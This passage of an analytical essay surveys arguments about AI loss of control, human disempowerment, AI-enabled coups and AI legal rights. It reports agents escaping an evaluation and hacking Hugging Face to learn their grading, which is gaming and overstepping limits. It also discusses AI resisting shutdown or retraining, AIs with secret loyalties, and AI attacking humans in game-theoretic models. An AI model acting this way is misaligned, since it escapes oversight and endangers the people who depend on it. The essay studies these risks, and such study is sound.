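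That essay is about people who misuse AI. It applies to AI with its own aims only if, as the original essay claims, the same defences would stop both. This is plausible for an agent that attacks a power station from outside, but less so for one that already works there and has the passwords.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then tested the view more directly. In the best-known one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and said that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they wrote that the problem of controlling AI agents remained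 unsolved. They thought control could keep pace with the agents' abilities if companies and governments funded better methods, turned existing research into usable tools and changed organisations so that people used them. They also wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious here than they were a year earlier, when they claimed that control did not seem particularly hard. They call themselves only cautiously optimistic, and the view now depends on both whether control is possible and whether companies will pay for it.

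Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that the word "tool" still fits AI. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he predicts that many agents will act with nobody in control of them or accountable for them, and he compares living with them to domesticating animals. He says switching off a rogue agent could be difficult because someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the computers it runs on and have the means to force a shutdown. Those computers might also be in a country that refuses to help. These difficulties arise with agents that have already escaped, so they are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prevent escapes, though they make mistakes in following that advice more serious.

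### Grace's Stone Age genius

Katja Grace (2022) reaches a similar view of human power with a different argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from the other side of the world. Bob is much less intelligent than Alice but much more powerful, so individual intelligence cannot explain the difference in power.

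Grace's explanation is that Bob's society gives him knowledge and equipment built up over thousands of years, and lets him coordinate with far more people than Alice ever met. Intelligence does not make an enormous difference within his society either, since geniuses today live much as other people do. An AI system with human-level intelligence and nothing else to draw on would be in Alice's position. To be as powerful as Bob, it would need access to the same knowledge, equipment and cooperation.

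An AI system can easily reach some of that stock, because it can read most of what people have written. The rest depends on other people. Bob would have much less power if he lost his job, his citizenship or his bank account, or if people stopped listening to him. An AI system's power would likewise depend on the rights, roles and pay that humans granted it, and they could grant it very little. Grace imagines a world in which people treat AI systems as they treat other technology or animals, directing them and not leaving them free to compete with humans on equal terms.

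She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If so, the story of Alice and Bob may imply a stronger position for AI than a simple comparison of intelligence would. That concession leaves only her claim that humans decide how much AI systems are allowed to have and do.

The Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against that claim, because nobody had granted the agents the access they obtained. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, and Kapoor and Narayanan think ordinary precautions would have stopped them. The episode shows that agents can take some things without permission, but not that they can keep operating without any. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about an escaped superintelligence, withholding permissions such as a bank account would do little to limit it.

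### People with AI tools as the rival

Grace also argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. If each new ability also becomes available as a tool, agents may never have an overwhelming advantage over people in the tasks that matter most.

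She sees some advantages that agents would keep. Some abilities may be impossible to build as tools. An agent can also fit every step of a job to the final goal, which a tool with information about only its own step cannot do. And using one's own mind is smoother than operating a tool. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will use it in the supermarket, where nobody else would bother to take out a calculator. But the few seconds it takes to find a calculator make no difference to someone buying a house, so she suspects that the gap will be smallest for large, important decisions. A smaller gap would mean that AI gained power more slowly, which would give people more time to stop it, though she does not claim that people with tools will stay ahead.

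The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* raises a difficulty for both Grace and Narayanan. It reads Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved on to work that needed brains. The post asks what people will do if machines replace brains too.

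Narayanan and Kapoor think people will say what they want AI to do and check that it does it. Factory workers used to make things by hand, and many now supervise machines. Similarly, as AI takes over more tasks, controlling it would become a growing share of human work. They expect that people will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish, but that the risks will discourage them.

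A person can keep control while making very few decisions. The owner of a delivery company may leave the routes to her drivers and still control the deliveries in Chin and colleagues' sense, but she needs a way to find out whether the parcels arrived. If an AI system writes the reports, suggests next year's goals and recommends its own replacement, she is closer to Aguirre's slow chief executive. Her control depends less on how many decisions she makes than on whether she can discover and reverse a bad decision without the system's help. Narayanan and Kapoor's audits and reversible actions help with this, but only if enough people still understand the business well enough to use them.

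### What distrust costs an AI agent

Grace argues that misaligned agents would also have trouble in the job market, because an agent is worth less to people who cannot trust it. Suppose an agent does £100 worth of work an hour, and its employer thinks it has a 1% chance in any hour of causing £5,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × £5,000 = £50 an hour, so the agent is worth only £50 an hour. If both cost the same, the employer would do better to hire a reliable person with AI tools who does £70 worth of work an hour. Grace notes that many employers already prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

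This gives companies a reason to avoid the most dangerous agents even if no law requires it, but the reason is weaker when somebody else pays for the damage. If the employer bore only a fifth of the £5,000, the agent would be worth £90 an hour to him, and he would choose it over the person. Grace expects companies to use more autonomous agents than would be best for society because some of the harm falls on others. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to make companies liable would address this. Liability would not help against an agent that behaved perfectly until it could gain by misbehaving, because nobody would have lowered its price to account for the risk.

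### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals whose survival depended partly on status. AI did not evolve this way, so it would not have the drive unless people built it in. Zador and LeCun worry more about people using AI as a weapon and about the damage it might do to the economy.

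Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards.

Grace has a better answer to Russell, which is that his argument applies most strongly to an agent that ranks all possible outcomes on one scale and takes every opportunity to get a better one. A thermostat also pursues a goal, but it does not acquire more resources to keep a room at the right temperature. Many useful AI systems could fall somewhere in between. One might plan and forecast like an executive trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because it had not learned to act that way. Goals with short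 deadlines are also safer. For example, a plan to get rich and invest in better chess would not help someone win the timed game she is playing now.

Grace argues that even an AI that pursued its goals relentlessly might have acceptable ones. People live together despite having different values, so she thinks an AI's values need only be close to human ones. Some writers fear that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose, a mistake that image generators trained on many faces almost never make. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison fails more generally, because an AI could learn exactly what people value and not care about it.

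The agents at Hugging Face fit Russell's argument better than Zador and LeCun's. They broke into another company to find out how an evaluation graded them, which didn't require a desire to rule anyone. They also fit Grace's account of systems that pursue some goals without trying to control everything, so they are weak evidence that agents in general will seek power.

### What would count against the view

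Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that a sudden advance in AI's abilities should not change anyone's mind about their view, because their view predicts slow effects even if abilities improve quickly. But their original essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and a sudden advance could refute either prediction. They admit that they have not specified how much better would count as meaningful. The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test. They give little weight to an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway, and researchers can hardly try to persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm.

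Rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential work would be more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if it happened before regulators could act. They had seen no example by April 2025, and they named the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch. They also plan to expand the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, to give warning when agents become able to transform a field. Such agents would be a harder test of their claims about barriers outside the technology.

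Narayanan and Kapoor's response to the 2026 incidents implies another test of their view, although they do not put it this way. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They could no longer blame carelessness if agents escaped from a company that had used those methods properly and invested in better ones.

Grace describes what the world might look like if her objections were right. Most demand would be for systems that turn an input into an output, like the text and image generators of 2022. Training would never produce an agent unexpectedly, and nobody would see AI systems making themselves more single-minded. Her expectation about demand already looks doubtful, since companies have eagerly adopted agents. But she also allows for a world full of AI systems that make plans and pursue goals for businesses without trying to take over anything else. Evidence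 against that version would have to show agents seeking money, access or influence well beyond what their tasks required.

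## The view that humans lose power when they are no longer needed

A third group of writers thinks people could keep control of AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and still lose power once rulers and employers no longer needed them. Their argument starts from a much older claim about why tyrants depend on the people they rule.

### Why rulers have needed the ruled

Around 1552 Étienne de La Boétie, a French student, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations put up with a single tyrant who has only the power they give him. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on other people's to spy on his subjects and beat them. La Boétie concluded that nobody needed to attack the tyrant, because he would fall if enough people stopped serving him.

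La Boétie also explained why this seldom happens. He thought guards did little to protect a tyrant, since more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. In his view, a chain of people who profit from the tyrant keeps him in power. Five or six influence him directly, six hundred profit under those six, and the six hundred find posts for six thousand more, who govern provinces or handle money. Millions may be attached to him through this chain. It makes him hard to remove, but it also requires him to keep a great many people satisfied.

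Almost two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising how easily the few govern the many, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that governments depend on opinion. People obey because they think the government benefits them, has a right to rule, or protects rightful property. Fear can add to a ruler's authority but cannot create it, because one man has too little physical strength to frighten everyone without other people's help. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

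The political theorist Hannah Arendt makes the same point about modern weapons in her essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969), which she expanded into the book *On Violence* (1970). She uses "power" more narrowly than most writers on AI do, to mean what people have when they act together. Power in this sense requires numbers of people, while violence can to some extent do without them because it relies on instruments. Governments have always been far better armed than rebels, yet revolutions succeed because that advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, she notes, the weapons changed hands within hours. During the 1968 protests in France, President de Gaulle travelled to see his generals and made concessions to get their support. Arendt observes that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

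Arendt allowed one exception. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reprints the sentence from *On Violence* in which she says that robot soldiers, by removing the human factor completely, could let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased. She also repeated a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by decades. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, nonetheless applies her condition, the complete removal of the human factor, to AI and to authoritarian governments that rely on violence.

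It would be hard for a ruler to stop needing people. Even with robot soldiers, he would need people to build and repair the robots and supply the electricity, and those people could go on strike. To depend on nobody, he would also need machines that did most of the work of the economy.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI did take over most of that work. By disempowerment they mean that humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They think this could come about through many small improvements in AI, with no sudden leap in its abilities and no plot. Their argument has six claims:

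1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: deliberately, for instance by voting, and indirectly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
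4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and use the influence to become wealthier.
6. If the systems fail together, humans would probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they could not feed or protect themselves.

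The second claim is the most original, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which people exercise deliberately through votes, strikes, boycotts and the choice of one brand over another, from implicit influence, which nobody has to exercise on purpose. A person in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, sailors, mechanics and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national income, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. So most of what the economy produces is for people who can buy things because their work is useful.

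Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Governments and firms that need people's work have some reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if they don't care about them. A government that closed every school would eventually run short of engineers, whether or not parents protested, and a firm that worked its staff to exhaustion would get worse work from them.

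States have seized property and committed genocide even while they relied on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny this, but they claim that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they needed humans to run them. A system that ran on machines could neglect those needs without collapsing for that reason.

The history of slavery shows how weak the limit can be, since masters needed their slaves' work but gave them almost no say. According to Arendt, masters could rule slaves who outnumbered them because the masters were organised. Being needed therefore gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, and usually only if they can do so together. This narrows the second claim without refuting it. Free workers who can form a union have much more to lose when an employer stops needing them than slaves who could never refuse to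 work.

### Taxes, security forces and the law

Kulveit and colleagues describe the mechanism in most detail for the state, beginning with tax revenue. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from people's wages and spending. An epidemic or a decade of bad schooling that cut their earnings by a tenth would cost the government about £7 billion a year. If AI companies later supplied £90 billion of the total, the same fall in earnings would cost it only £1 billion. A purely self-interested minister, who would once have been foolish to neglect public health, might then get away with it.

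Some states already live on money that their citizens do not earn, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states. Because such a government has little need to tax its citizens, it has less reason to bargain with them, and they take less part in politics. It can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to become similarly independent of its people.

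Oil states are a useful comparison but weak evidence for a general law. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and remained one, so the effect of oil money seems to depend on a country's existing institutions. The comparison might also understate the danger. An oil-rich king still has to pay human soldiers and worry about what they think of him, as Hume pointed out about the sultan. A government with automated forces might not need even soldiers' loyalty.

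Human security forces can restrain a government by refusing particular orders. They can also overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them badly or harms the part of the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both restraints by replacing soldiers and police, and by making surveillance good enough to stop protests before they grow. Citizens would then lose revolution as a last resort.

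The law sets out what the state owes people, but how well it protects them depends on the judgement of the people who write, interpret and enforce it. A family facing eviction may get another month because a clerk notices a mistake in the papers or a judge thinks the landlord is being unreasonable. An automated court could be fairer or harsher, and it would certainly be quicker. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become so complicated that nobody could use them without an AI's help. The family would still have its rights but could no longer tell by itself when somebody had violated them.

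### How people could lose power while every system works

On this account, many choices that each made sense to the person making them can add up to a loss of human power, even if no AI system rebels. For example, a tax office installs software that finds fraud, a company replaces its accountants with AI, and a general buys drones that follow orders exactly. Each system does what its buyer wanted, and an audit would find it working properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on access and spending would not help, because no system is misbehaving.

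Competition pushes both firms and states to keep replacing people with AI. A country that keeps people in its armed forces, for example, may fear a rival that has automated. Using AI also lets employers avoid some of the costs of employing people, such as minimum wages and social security contributions. Students may see little point in training for work that a machine will soon do, and human skill would then decline before the machine arrives.

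Even if people notice the trend, they may find it hard to reverse with the usual remedies. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on its payments, which would give the state power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People would rely on the state to correct the economy just as the state had less reason to serve them.

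People might also live comfortably for a long time while they lose power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities. A household could have twice its present income in an economy a hundred times larger, most of which served purposes that no human had chosen. It would struggle only if AI operations began to outbid it for land and energy. In a simplified model they include, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If the model is right, rising wages would at first make worries about disempowerment seem mistaken.

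If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that controlling AI will become a growing share of human work, employers and governments will still need people. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that competition will reward whoever cuts that work first, and that AI will do too much too quickly for humans to supervise it closely. Some of the facts in dispute could be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Until those figures exist, the steps in their account are plausible, but the trend they describe has not been measured.

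### AI-enabled coups

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether power would pass to a few people or, in effect, to AI systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a few people could gain power quickly. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI of 2025. With such AI, a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might no longer need La Boétie's chain of six, six hundred and six thousand supporters.

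Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In the first, singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one leader above everything else. The researchers do not expect this by default, since lawmakers and the press would push for military AI that obeys the law. But a leader could get it by pressing hard for it in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

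An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army or the public but advances somebody else's interests when it has the chance. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive of a leading AI company who has replaced most of its engineers with AI. The executive could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until armies were buying AI with the same loyalty. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims as an experiment. In 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a major model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Better AI could make loyalties harder to find, but it could also give auditors better tools. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the case in which the auditors' AI is much weaker than the company's.

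The third way is exclusive access to AI. If AI systems came to match the human brain's efficiency, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent copies by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. A small group that kept such a workforce to itself could use it to design weapons without employing anyone who might alert the press, or to hack military robots and take control of them. The group might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

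Each of these routes makes the others easier. An executive with exclusive access to an AI could more easily hide its loyalty, and a president could ask an AI strategist how to get loyal machines past the courts. The leader would also need fewer allies after taking over. A traditional dictator has to keep rewarding the officers who put him in power, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with AI could replace even those officers.

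This danger remains even if developers succeed in making AI do what they want, since the wrong person may be giving the instructions. It also remains if they fail. A reader of the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, which presents the same report, comments that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with force and could not easily use other people to monitor it.

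Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would try this. They show what could become possible, and how likely that is depends on who holds these posts and what rules are in place before the machines arrive.

### An order to fire on a crowd

Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders troops to fire on fifty thousand people in the main square. If the troops are human, the order has to pass through people who can obstruct it. A general may ask for it in writing, and a colonel may report that his vehicles will not start. Some of the hundred soldiers who finally receive the order have cousins in the crowd and may refuse to fire.

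If each of the hundred soldiers independently has a one in ten chance of refusing, ten will refuse on average, and the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. Real soldiers watch each other, so a few refusals may set off many more, or fear may prevent the first. Either way, the president has to consider what armed men might do after disobeying him, and he may decide not to give the order. Much of the protection people get from soldiers' freedom to refuse probably comes from deterring rulers from giving such orders.

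If the soldiers were replaced by a hundred armed robots running the same AI model, and that model also had a one in ten chance of refusing, the robots would probably all make the same decision, because they are copies with the same information. There would then be about a 90% chance that every robot fires. The average number of refusals would still be ten, but in practice the president would face either none or a hundred. He would also have no colonels reporting faulty vehicles.

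The robots' behavior depends on choices people made earlier. If the developers put the president's orders above the law, the robots fire. If they put the law first and did it well, the robots might be more reliable than any human regiment, since a robot has no career to lose. But Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems may know less about the situation than a person would and be easier to fool. The president's staff could tell the robots that the people in the square were armed rebels and that a court had approved the order. A soldier told the same story could call his sister to check whether it was true.

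Davidson and colleagues propose, among other remedies, buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would restore some of the variety that a human army naturally has. If the robots in the square came from three companies and ran on models with different training, the president would need all three groups to obey him, or at least not to interfere with one another.

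Even if human troops carried out a massacre, railway workers and tax officials might go on strike afterwards, and the president could not run the country without them. Davidson and colleagues expect strikes to be much less effective where AI can do the strikers' jobs. That would fully meet the exception Arendt allowed, since the president would need neither soldiers nor mechanics.

Human armies have fired on crowds too often to be a dependable safeguard. But human soldiers have some ability to refuse orders, whether or not their government wants them to have it. An automated army can refuse only if someone builds in that ability and nobody with enough authority removes it.

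### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts of humans gradually losing power leave out the people who would fight back. He says Kulveit and his colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, and that they treat society as passively watching its own decline. They mention revolt only in passing, and assume that security forces with AI would contain it.

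Jedlička has plenty of historical examples of workers resisting machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt the data that models learn from, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which drew attention to rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. He also expects events to unfold differently in the European Union, which has a tradition of protecting workers, than in China or the United States, whereas Kulveit and his colleagues describe a loss that is "global and permanent".

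Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, so the charge that they ignore resistance is a little unfair. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and that the resulting policies would make the companies richer still. They also think a country that held back to protect its citizens might fall behind countries that did not. These are reasons resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the conflict would go. If the companies won after twenty years of strikes and changes of government, that would be very different from a smooth decline.

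His historical cases don't support his argument well enough. The machine-breakers are evidence that people resist, but he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. They also failed at a time when the country still needed huge numbers of workers. Later generations had more success partly because they could stop the factories, an advantage that Kulveit and his colleagues expect people to lose.

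Much therefore depends on when people act. La Boétie's advice to stop serving a tyrant works only while the tyrant needs servants. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the simplified model, many people may feel no urge to protest until striking no longer gives them leverage. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, which Kulveit and his colleagues think could be too late.

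Jedlička's best answer is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, strong enough to change how companies develop AI or governments regulate it. Savers who expect a bank to fail can bring down even a sound bank by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expected to lose their influence could use it while they still had it to prevent that loss. This makes Kulveit's sixth claim, that disempowerment would probably follow, much less certain. It does not show that people would keep their influence if they waited, and Jedlička does not predict which side would win.

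### Owners and voters who do not work

Another objection is that many people already have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners vote, and governments court them. Shareholders collect dividends without working for them. If AI put everyone in a similar position, people might keep their claims on the economy without having to work.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They say people could keep benefiting from growth through ownership, redistribution or a basic income, so they distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. But they doubt that ownership is enough to keep people powerful while the economy changes quickly. They cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only a relative loss, because many of those families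 stayed rich. Most ordinary people would welcome a future in which they fared as well as a Victorian duke.

A more serious worry, which they take from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, is that people could become too weak to defend their property. Hume's essay helps explain why. He thought governments rested partly on the opinion that owners have a right to their property, and that this opinion mattered because the people who held it also held the force. If automated systems held the force instead, a shareholder's title would protect him only as far as those systems, or the people directing them, upheld it. A machine that reliably enforced property law might protect him very well, so his security would depend on the machine's instructions.

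Hume also observed that a class with a great deal of property but no place in the constitution can be shut out of power for centuries, while a propertied class with even a small share of power can gradually enlarge it, as the House of Commons did in England. Citizens who entered an automated economy with both company shares and working elections would be in the same position as the Commons. But most people own very little, so this would protect them only if governments spread ownership before wages fell.

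Voters face a similar problem. A pensioner's vote counts today because officials report the result honestly and soldiers will not keep a defeated president in office, and those officials and soldiers are people who expect to grow old themselves. If AI took over their jobs, the vote could still count if the AI systems followed the law and several institutions could check that they did. Parliament could require this while it still had human soldiers and officials to enforce it, but a president who already had an obedient automated army would have little reason to comply.

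## The view that law and bargains can protect humans without full control

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live among far more capable machines on terms similar to those of a foreign couple who retire to Spain. The couple cannot command the Spanish police or vote in a Spanish general election, and after a few years they may have no skill that anyone there would pay for. They are still usually safe, because Spanish courts protect their flat and savings much as they protect a Spaniard's.

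The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes the 2009 blog post in which Hanson compares that future to choosing a nation to retire in. People would have few skills to offer, so they should mostly care whether the robots are law-abiding enough to respect human property. He expects that in such a rich world, the "retirement income" from that property would buy people a "comfortable if not central place". Bales would call this disenfranchisement, because people would live well but no longer decide where civilisation was going. Hanson promises people less than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but his view doesn't depend on humans keeping the robots under command.

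His proposal depends on the robots using the same law with people as they use to keep the peace among themselves. Breaking a shared law against one group weakens its protection for the others. If Spanish officials began seizing the flats of foreign pensioners, Spanish owners would fear for their own. Similarly, a robot that took people's savings would weaken the rules that protected its own factory. But this works only if robots need property law among themselves, and ten thousand copies of one model with one goal might not need it.

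### Salib and Goldstein's game

Hanson's argument doesn't explain why machines strong enough to ignore the law would obey it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a reason based on trade. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Their case is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

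The argument concerns misaligned AGIs of moderate power, which can think strategically and might escape human control but could lose a fight with humans. Legally, such a system is its developer's property. The developer will want to shut it down or retrain it if, for example, it shares 40% of the developer's goals, because it is less useful than a replacement that shares 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disempower people in general, because police and governments would take the developer's side.

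Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrations, but their order matters. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

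A law against deleting AI systems might not be enough to prevent conflict. Suppose humans make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that its payoff from obeying is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a fight worth 1,000, and humans prefer its labour to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works only if humans can give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Here they divide the 5,000 that an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth. If that value were 3,999, they could not do both. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, because every improvement leaves humans with less.

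A contract can leave both sides better off. An AI needs computing power, and humans own all the computers. A company might give an AI computing time to use for the AI's own purposes in return for a new vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, each side would be tempted to take what the other supplied without giving anything back. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, a cheat gets 5 and the victim 0, an honest exchange gives each side 3, and no exchange gives each side 1. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

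Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, because if the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Each exchange earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack happens once and trade can go on. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 3 × 1,667 = 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

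Contracts would be of little use to an AI if its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, so Salib and Goldstein would also give AIs the rights to own property and to sue. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and often targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners could not recover loans to merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant.

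### How much trade would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value a gain less the later it comes. They say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI less patient than that would attack no matter how long trade could last.

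The same formula applies if trade might end. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that attacks gets 5,000 in total, whenever it attacks. If there is a 0.05% chance after each exchange that humans will have nothing more to sell, the AI can expect 3/0.0005 = 6,000 from trading, so it keeps the peace. If the chance is 0.1%, it can expect only 3,000, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed last round, because an AI that knew which exchange was the last would have no further trade to lose. The model also assumes that an attacker doesn't keep its earlier profits on top of the 5,000. If it could, only future trade would deter it.

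Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other. A player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. If long-run trade is worth 6,000, a player should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough.

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise. But the model treats humans as a single player. A real AI would have to judge many governments and thousands of companies, and one of them could undo years of trust by seizing an AI's earnings.

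There is some evidence that trade between groups of people reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of studies of trade and war found about twice as many linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. In all these cases both sides were human and needed roughly the same things, so they are weak evidence about trade with an AI that may soon need nothing from humans.

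### What humans could offer

People might still have something to sell even if AI systems become better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein explain this idea, which economists call comparative advantage, with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant even though she could do the job faster herself.

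They then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It maintains computers better than people do, but while its chips are guiding a repair robot, they can't be used to find primes. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after the machines, perhaps in vaccines. It will never run out of primes to look for, so it could go on hiring them. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy too.

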